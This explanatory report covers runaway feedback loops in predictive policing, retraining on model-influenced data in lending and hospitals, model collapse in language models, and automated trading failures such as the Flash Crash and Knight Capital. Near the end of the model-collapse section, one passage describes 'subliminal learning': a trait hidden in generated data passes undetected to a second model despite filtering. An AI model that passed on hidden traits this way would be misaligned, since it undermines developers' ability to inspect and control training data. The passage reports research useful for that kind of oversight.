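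The Markup (2021), a non-profit news site that investigated PredPol, notes that the company's founders carried out this research. The paper is fairly open about its limits. It compares the software with analysts, who may have sent patrols to the same neighbourhoods, and it cannot show whether the arrests were already biased. It does not cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It also offers little evidence about the runaway loop, because the algorithm did not learn from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" about systems trained on arrests or on crimes that police choose whether to pursue.

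In the Southwest trials, an average of 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still there after thirty days, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the analyst's. A runaway feedback loop would produce such repetition, but so would a formula that gives weight to a year of records in places where crime really is persistent.

### Loops that run in both directions

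Patrols can also reduce the number of crimes recorded. If officers deter burglars, residents report fewer burglaries from the patrolled box, and the box drops in the next ranking. In Southwest, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent when officers patrolled them. Mohler and colleagues took this as a sign of deterrence, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

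*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides better evidence, from a large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol forecast, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places that officers had been told to patrol with similar places that the old settings would have put on the map.

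Putting boxes on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per thousand boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have risen, but the evidence for this is weaker. This pattern fits the distinction between reported and discovered crime, since police discover most traffic offences themselves. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime used in the forecast. The patrols also widened the gap between Black and white arrest rates for traffic incidents and for serious violent crime, where arrests of white people fell. The Los Angeles trials found no such effect, but they compared two maps across whole divisions, while Jabri compared patrolled boxes with unpatrolled ones.

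The evidence for a runaway loop is therefore uneven. Ensign and colleagues proved that one occurs in an urn model with two areas that counts only discovered crimes. Researchers have also simulated it with Oakland's records, once with an assumed discovery rate and once with the urn model's rules. They have observed in the field that patrols change how much crime police record, which is part of the mechanism. None of the field studies here followed a department through repeated refits to see whether its patrols converged on a few places.

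### Plainfield, where officers ignored the map

Patrols that change the records also make forecasts harder to check. Suppose the software flags a box, an officer goes there and nobody reports a crime. The forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have scared off a thief. If the officer records a crime, it may be one that no one would have noticed otherwise. An evaluator therefore has to exclude the places that police visited and measure accuracy in the rest.

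The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of such visits, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to use. The others gave it little or nothing, saying that they did not have the records or that the records were not public. A department without these records also could not apply the urn repair.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* covers the software's 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between February and December 2018. Excluding the 129 predictions for which officers were in the predicted area at the predicted time left 23,631. Fewer than 100 of these matched a crime of the predicted type later reported in that place during that shift. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries. Including the 129 excluded predictions made no significant difference, according to The Markup's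 account of its method.

These rates make the software look worse than it was, because police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in those months. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of the 336, or 10 percent. That is higher than the 4.7 percent in Southwest Los Angeles, but Plainfield is a small city and the boxes covered a larger share of it. Still, the success rate is what matters to an officer deciding whether to drive to a box. The software issued about 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of all kinds in one day.

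The Plainfield case cannot establish whether a feedback loop existed, because police there said they never used the software to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the department barely used the software and eventually got rid of it. A feedback loop requires officers to follow the map, and in Plainfield their lack of interest prevented this, although nobody had designed that as a safeguard.

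### Crime prediction in 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Meanwhile, governments have started larger projects. In August 2025 the British government announced a crime map that will combine data from police, councils and social services. According to Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype*, the map had an initial budget of £4 million, with a prototype due in April 2026 and use across England and Wales planned by 2030. Science and Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) reports that the Home Office also put £115 million into a national centre for AI in policing in January 2026.

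In the United States, the Border Patrol uses software to pick out individual drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a system that searches records from automatic number-plate readers, labels some cars' travel patterns "suspicious" and flags those cars for officers to stop. The headline of Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) refers to another source of data. Any crime officers find in such a stop is a discovered crime, since they would not have stopped the car without the flag. If the software were trained on the results of its stops, it would behave much like the plain urn, because there would be no reports from residents to weaken the feedback.

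Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits. A European police force would therefore break the law if it used profiles alone to build a list like Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 people. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the Chicago list with no violent record, in 2013 to warn him against committing crimes.

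The word "solely" narrows the ban. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Such systems count as high-risk and carry other duties under the Act. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the ban does not cover forecasts about places, companies or administrative offences. *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, adds that the exemption for places ends where police use location data to profile a person.

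PredPol's maps would therefore have been outside the ban, even though researchers have proved and simulated the runaway loop in place-based forecasting. The prohibition protects people from suspicion based on a profile and does not address how a model's outputs change its data. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, no regulator had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

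## Retraining on data the model has influenced: theory and experiments

In the urn model of policing, runaway feedback sent every patrol to one area in the long run. Retraining a model on data it has influenced can also have other results. The model may settle on predictions that further retraining leaves unchanged, or it may gradually get worse. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly the model influences its data and on what other data it receives.

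### When retraining settles down

Someone who fits a new formula to weather records does not change the weather. Most statistical theory assumes this kind of separation between a model and its data, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped the assumption. They write $\theta$ for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once an organisation uses a model with those settings. Retraining then follows the rule

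$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)} \, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is one example, such as a borrower's record and whether the borrower repaid, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on it. The rule picks the settings with the smallest average error on the data that the previous settings, $\theta_t$, produced. A model is performatively stable if the rule returns the same settings, which means they already have the smallest average error on the data they produce.

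Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The three symbols mean:

- $\varepsilon$ (sensitivity) limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' settings differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ units.
- $\gamma$ (strong convexity) is the least amount by which the error curve bends. If $\gamma$ is large, the curve has a sharp lowest point, and a small change in the data cannot move that point far.
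- $\beta$ (smoothness) limits how quickly the slope of the error curve changes when the settings or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The condition makes this factor less than one, so the distance keeps shrinking.

Take the bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky. Suppose 10 percent of a group would default at the ordinary rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the actual default rate by $\varepsilon$ points. If the bank measures error by squared distance, its best prediction is the average outcome in the latest data, so each new estimate is

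$$x_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon x_t$$

For squared error $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, and the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$. The bank starts with an estimate of zero.

| Round of retraining | Estimate if ε = 0.5 | Estimate if ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 19.9 | 114.4 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit |

The distance to 20 halves every round in the middle column, while each rise in the last column is 10 percent larger than the one before. A real default rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and the formula stops being useful well before the rate gets that high.

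Sometimes a prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road after a concert that the road jams. If drivers react only mildly to the forecast, retraining can still settle. But if every driver avoids the road when the app predicts a jam and takes it when the app predicts clear traffic, each forecast turns out wrong. The retrained forecast then flips every round, and no stable point exists.

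Retraining is guaranteed to settle when the sensitivity is below $\gamma/\beta$. At or above that threshold, Perdomo and colleagues could construct cases in which it never settles, but other systems may still settle. In their simulation, which used the records of 18,357 people, loan applicants altered three items, including their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants altered these items a little, but failed to settle when they altered them a lot. A method that makes one small correction per round also settled at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities in the simulation met the condition that guarantees this method will settle.

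A bank would not normally know its own $\varepsilon$. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that in a loop as simple as the one above, the bank can calculate it from three successive estimates. The estimates 10, 15 and 17.5 rise by 5 and then by 2.5, and the second rise is half the first, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Subtracting half of 10 from 15 then gives the 10 percent who would default at the ordinary rate. This method works even if the estimates diverge, but not if lending conditions change between rounds.

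Hardt also shows that penalising large predictions during training can make a loop with strong feedback settle. With a penalty that halves each estimate, the runaway bank's rule becomes $x_{t+1} = (10 + 1.1x_t)/2$, which settles at 11.1. This prediction is deliberately too low, since about 22 percent of the borrowers would then default. That matters less for a video feed, which only has to put videos in the right order. If feedback is equally strong for every video, the penalty shrinks all the scores in proportion and doesn't change their order.

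### Stable but not good

When the bank's estimate settles at 20 percent, it is exactly right, and the bank's own interest charges cause half of the defaults.

A stable model need not have the smallest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose odds respond to the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the model forecasts 50 percent, and that each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the real chance by two points. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. A forecast of 83 percent is too high, because the coin then lands heads 77 percent of the time. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

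If the model influences its data only weakly, the gap between the stable model and the one with the least error is small, and the stable one is much easier to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator can check for stability by retraining once and seeing whether anything changes. To confirm that a model has the least error, the operator would have to know what data every alternative model would lead to. Both tests consider only prediction errors, so neither covers harm to borrowers.

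### Hospital warnings that spoil the records

Some models are meant to prompt action that prevents the outcomes they predict. Suppose 100 intensive-care patients have the same alarming test results, and 40 of them would die with ordinary care. Doctors act on a model's warning and save 20 of the 40. The hospital's records now show 20 deaths among the 100 patients. A model retrained on these records will rate the same test results as half as dangerous, although the disease has not changed.

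In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect with 130,000 real admissions to intensive care at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models' warnings and how well the treatment worked, and changed the patients' outcomes accordingly.

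They set each model to catch 90 percent of the patients who would come to harm. They then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients for whom it gives no warning.

| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | It loses 9 to 39 percent of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney model first, then builds a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8 to 15 percent of its specificity |
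| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent |

For example, if a model's specificity started at 80 percent, the worst loss in the first row would raise false alarms from 20 to about 51 in every 100 patients who were not in danger. The second row shows that a model can also spoil the training data for a different model built later, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it.

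Hospitals usually retrain a model when its accuracy fades. That is reasonable if the patients have changed, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). But if accuracy has faded because the warnings work, retraining can make the model worse. To tell which has happened, a hospital has to know which patients the model affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals promptly start tracking those patients. The team also advises developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital first, which is relevant to the rules for medical devices that change after approval.

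The numbers come from a simulation, and the team acknowledges that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model's advice or how much good it will do. There is little evidence from working hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review, found only a few randomised trials of models in use, and reports that many AI warning systems had no effect on deaths. A warning that changes no outcomes also leaves the training data intact, so the problem is largest for the most useful systems.

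German job centres could face the same problem if they use a model to give training places to people who are likely to stay unemployed. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied what an agency can learn from trying such a model in one region before using it nationally. They calculated an upper limit on how much the model's error could differ between the trial and the whole country, and illustrated it with German labour records from 1975 to 2017. The limit rose as the model sent more people to training. In the worst case, the people in the trial behave as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite, so the model is far more accurate in the trial than it will be nationally.

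### Models trained on the output of earlier models

An editorial published with the hospital study compared the problem to one in language models. A language model writes text, people publish it, and a developer collects it to train the next model. This loop is more direct than the hospital one because nobody has to act on a prediction.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when such a loop repeats and called the result model collapse. In the early stage, a model stops producing rare cases (the tails of the distribution). In the late stage, its output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

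The team took a small language model from Meta, with 125 million adjustable numbers, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text. This improved its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model rates real text, from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The model then wrote a continuation of each passage in the collection, producing an artificial data set of the same size. The team trained the next generation of the model on that set and repeated the process.

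Later generations kept part of the improvement but got steadily worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage on church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team mixed a random 10 percent of the original text into every generation's training data and also trained for longer, performance declined only slightly.

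### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Sampling alone can cause collapse, even if the model is of exactly the right kind. Imagine a program that draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. It measures the width of each curve by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The program does not know the true mean, so it uses the mean of its 100 numbers, which tends to lie closer to those numbers than the true mean does. The fitted variance therefore comes out 1 percent too low on average, and the next round starts from the narrower curve. After 100 rounds the average fitted variance is

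$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \sigma_0^2 \approx 0.37\,\sigma_0^2$$

or about 37 percent of the original variance, $\sigma_0^2$.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by 99 instead of 100. The average variance over many runs then stays at its starting value, but only because a few runs end with unusually wide curves. About half still end below 36 percent of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with the correction, the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) contains a similar proof for any fixed sample of at least three numbers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, because no developer can afford to train many parallel series of large models and average them.

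Larger samples slow the shrinkage a great deal. With 10,000 numbers per round, the average variance after 100 rounds would still be 99 percent of the original. Larger samples protect rare items much less. A phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 sentences. If the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, the phrase is permanently lost. A model could therefore lose much of its rare knowledge while its ordinary output still looked normal.

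### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve program and the harsher of the two Wikipedia experiments both discard their old data each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that real training sets usually grow. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion.

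They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, either replacing the stories each round with the latest model's output or adding that output to everything already collected. Error rose when the data was replaced but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. They also tried a data set that grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone did not explain the benefit of accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which suggests that the first data set can be synthetic as long as it stays in the training data.

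Error also rose faster when the models chose the most probable words more often. Shumailov and colleagues had generated text by searching for probable continuations, so their experiment may well have lost variety faster than it would have with ordinary random sampling.

For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could calculate the difference exactly. Suppose each round adds $T$ examples with $d$ variables and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds the expected errors are

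$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

With replacement, every round adds the same amount of noise, so after 100 rounds the squared error is 100 times that of the first model. With accumulation, the batch added in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as the first batch's did. Summed over any number of rounds, these contributions stay below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's squared error.

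This limit applies to linear regression, and the experiments with other models covered only a few rounds. Accumulation worked less well in one of these experiments, which used a model that generated pictures of faces. It slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### Synthetic data on purpose

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit. *Position* (2025), which argues that the public alarm misreads the evidence, counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that, under one of the strictest definitions, as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This proof and the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right, because a model's error can stop falling without starting to rise.

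Researchers also disagree about how much human data a developer needs. In Hardt's analysis of language models, any fixed share is enough. If 10 percent of each round's data is human and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human data shrinks by 10 percent per round, to a tenth of its size after 22 rounds. Keeping all the old synthetic text limits new errors but also preserves old ones, so the gap shrinks more slowly. If half of what the developer adds each round is human data, going from 100 rounds to 400 only about halves the gap.

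*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Part of the disagreement probably comes from sampling. Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round, so a model trained only on its own output would not change. With finite samples, such a model drifts, as the bell curve example shows. Hardt's result shows that real data pull a model back, but not how much real data a developer needs to outweigh the drift.

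Developers increasingly produce synthetic data on purpose, especially for the later stages of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that identifies the skills a model lacks, generates exercises for them and adds randomness to steer away from the most probable outputs. In Shumailov's loop, by contrast, nobody chose or checked the data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing, as long as the model supplying the data is itself anchored to stable sources.

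Complete collapse therefore looks avoidable for a developer who keeps the original data and selects synthetic data carefully. Losing rare knowledge is the more likely harm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats collapse as the main risk of training on a model's own output, and adds that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes the model more fragile. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that collapse is generally considered irreversible. That is true of a closed loop, but a developer with an archive of the original data can train a new model from it. Newcomers without an archive must rely on the current web, where Shumailov and colleagues saw no clear way to track machine-written text at scale.

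Xie and Hu list early signs that developers can watch for: a rising probability for common words, fewer distinct phrases, and worse results on rare subjects. They propose returning to an earlier model when these measures cross a threshold. Such checks would miss subliminal learning, another problem they describe. Researchers gave one model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained a second model on that data. The second model showed the same preference, as long as both had started from the same base model. Filtering the data did not prevent this, and a person reading it would have found nothing about owls to remove.

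## Automated trading: the 2010 Flash Crash, Knight Capital and the rules on speed

In automated trading, software decides when to buy or sell and sends the orders without a person approving each one. Speed alone can put such software beyond human control, even if it learns nothing. In the two best-documented failures, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the Knight Capital breakdown of 1 August 2012, the programs followed fixed rules and no model retrained on its own results, but the programs acted faster than people could work out what was going wrong.

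### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes, and no news explained the fall or the recovery. That September, staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in a joint report, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

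On 6 May 2010, worries about European government debt had been pushing prices down since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about twenty minutes. Earlier that year, the company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

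Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts and were starting to sell them. Few other buyers were left, so the firms traded largely with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

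A seller might tie its pace to volume because high volume usually means that plenty of people are willing to buy. Here much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, which made the program sell faster. This was a feedback loop in which the program's rule never changed. Suppose each contract it sold led to $k$ contracts of trading within a minute. The program would then sell another $0.09k$ contracts, so its selling could sustain itself without outside volume only if $k$ exceeded $1/0.09$, or about 11.

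By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered about 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. At that moment the exchange's software, which its operator CME Group calls stop logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when filling the waiting orders would move the price too far at once. Buyers returned after the pause, and prices rose even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. By 2:55 the E-mini was back at its earlier price.

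Individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved unusually far, and when the systems stopped, the firms' buy orders disappeared from the market. In some shares, the only orders left were placeholders at prices nobody had expected to trade at. Within about four minutes, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier.

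### Who or what caused it

CME Group (2010) disputed that the fund company's order was to blame. It calculated that the order made up less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran, and less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The company sold more than half of the contracts while the market was recovering.

Those percentages count every trade, including those in which fast traders passed contracts among themselves. The joint report also gives net sales, or what each group sold minus what it bought. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors selling for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts net, of which the program accounted for about 35,000. Longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. The order was very large by this measure, which is the better one because fast traders who resell contracts within seconds are not lasting buyers.

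Fast trading firms probably did not set off the crash by suddenly changing how they traded. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, compared E-mini trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This also means that they cannot be relied on to absorb a very large sale.

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's program placed very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the market came close, so they almost never traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on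 6 May, and they made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders. Sarao admitted manipulating prices that day and on at least eleven others. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching other market cheats.

Sarao's confession does not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. His program cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) analysed every E-mini order, including those that never led to a trade, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They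 could not rule out that some program reacted to those distant orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what their programs did.

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in trading between exchanges also contributed to the crash. Traders normally keep prices in line across exchanges by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. Just before the crash this broke down, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash. This fits the joint report's account, since a large sell order pushes prices down further in a market cut off from other buyers.

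It is also unclear whether the five-second pause ended the fall. CME Group pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling the moment trading paused, while the stock market, which had no pause, kept going down. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reports began to carry a label marking them as delayed. Traders may have stayed away because the prices looked wrong and come back once the label explained why. The pause and the labels came so close together that the data may never separate their effects.

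### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a feature called Power Peg in its order router, the program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

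In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server activated Power Peg for 212 customer orders. Without the counter, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.

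Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked the limit to any control that could stop an order. The monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

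Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had the old code and also began activating Power Peg for incoming orders.

When the orders stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. For 37 of the companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading, and the share price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

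### Damage per minute

The loss from a runaway system is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time people need to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the system:

$$L = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so $r$ averaged about $10 million a minute. The table applies that average to shorter times.

| Time until the orders stop | Approximate loss |
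|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 1 second | $170,000 |

The real rate of loss varied. It presumably rose when the other seven servers joined in, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later unwound its positions. The average is still good enough to show that a louder alarm after 9:30 would have saved little, because staff noticed the growing position almost at once and spent nearly all of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the trading.

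Before trading began at 9:30, the fault cost Knight almost nothing, and anyone who understood the first email had 89 minutes, plenty of time to find the missing code. After that, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have crossed its $2 million limit within the first second.

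### Pauses and price bands

A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when a price moves past a set limit. During the pause $r$ is zero, and people have time to notice and decide. US exchanges have had a market-wide circuit breaker since the crash of October 1987, but it did not trigger on 6 May 2010. Under the rules adopted since, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. These two pauses apply only until 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day at any time. CME Group uses price limits at the same three percentages for its stock index futures, so traders can't simply move their selling there.

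Since 2013 each US share has also had its own moving price band. The exchanges take the share's average price over the past five minutes and refuse trades more than a set percentage above or below it, 5 percent for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not fall to one cent in three minutes, as they did in the Flash Crash.

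The price bands worked worst on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, most of them in the first hour or so. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades like a single share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, traders often could not tell what the basket was worth because some of its shares had not opened or had paused, and they could not be sure they would be able to trade the fund. Many held back, and some funds sold for 20 percent or more below the value of their holdings. Some funds resumed trading at a poor price, hit the band again and were halted once more. Exchanges have since changed how trading restarts after a halt.

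China's market-wide circuit breaker, which came into force in January 2016, did worse. It paused trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 percent and ended trading for the day at 7 percent. Both limits were triggered on the first day and again three days later, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that once the first was triggered, investors had good reason to sell before the second halted trading for the day.

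Trading pauses seem to work best when a price has moved for no good reason and linked exchanges stop together. CME's stop logic paused trading in individual contracts 77 times in 2010, mostly without anyone outside the market noticing. The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020. The halts did not end the fall in prices, but that fall had a real cause, the Covid-19 pandemic, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

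### Checks before an order, and the kill switch

Circuit breakers respond to price moves, so they act only after bad orders have reached the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to check orders before they get there. The broker's controls must block any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or appears to duplicate earlier orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

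The rule already applied to Knight, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. Knight's checks examined orders before they entered the router, but the fault was in the router itself. No check compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had asked for. In their compliance review, staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

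Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over the router, the SEC's first under the rule, according to SEC (2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had given other brokers a far stronger reason to check their own routers.

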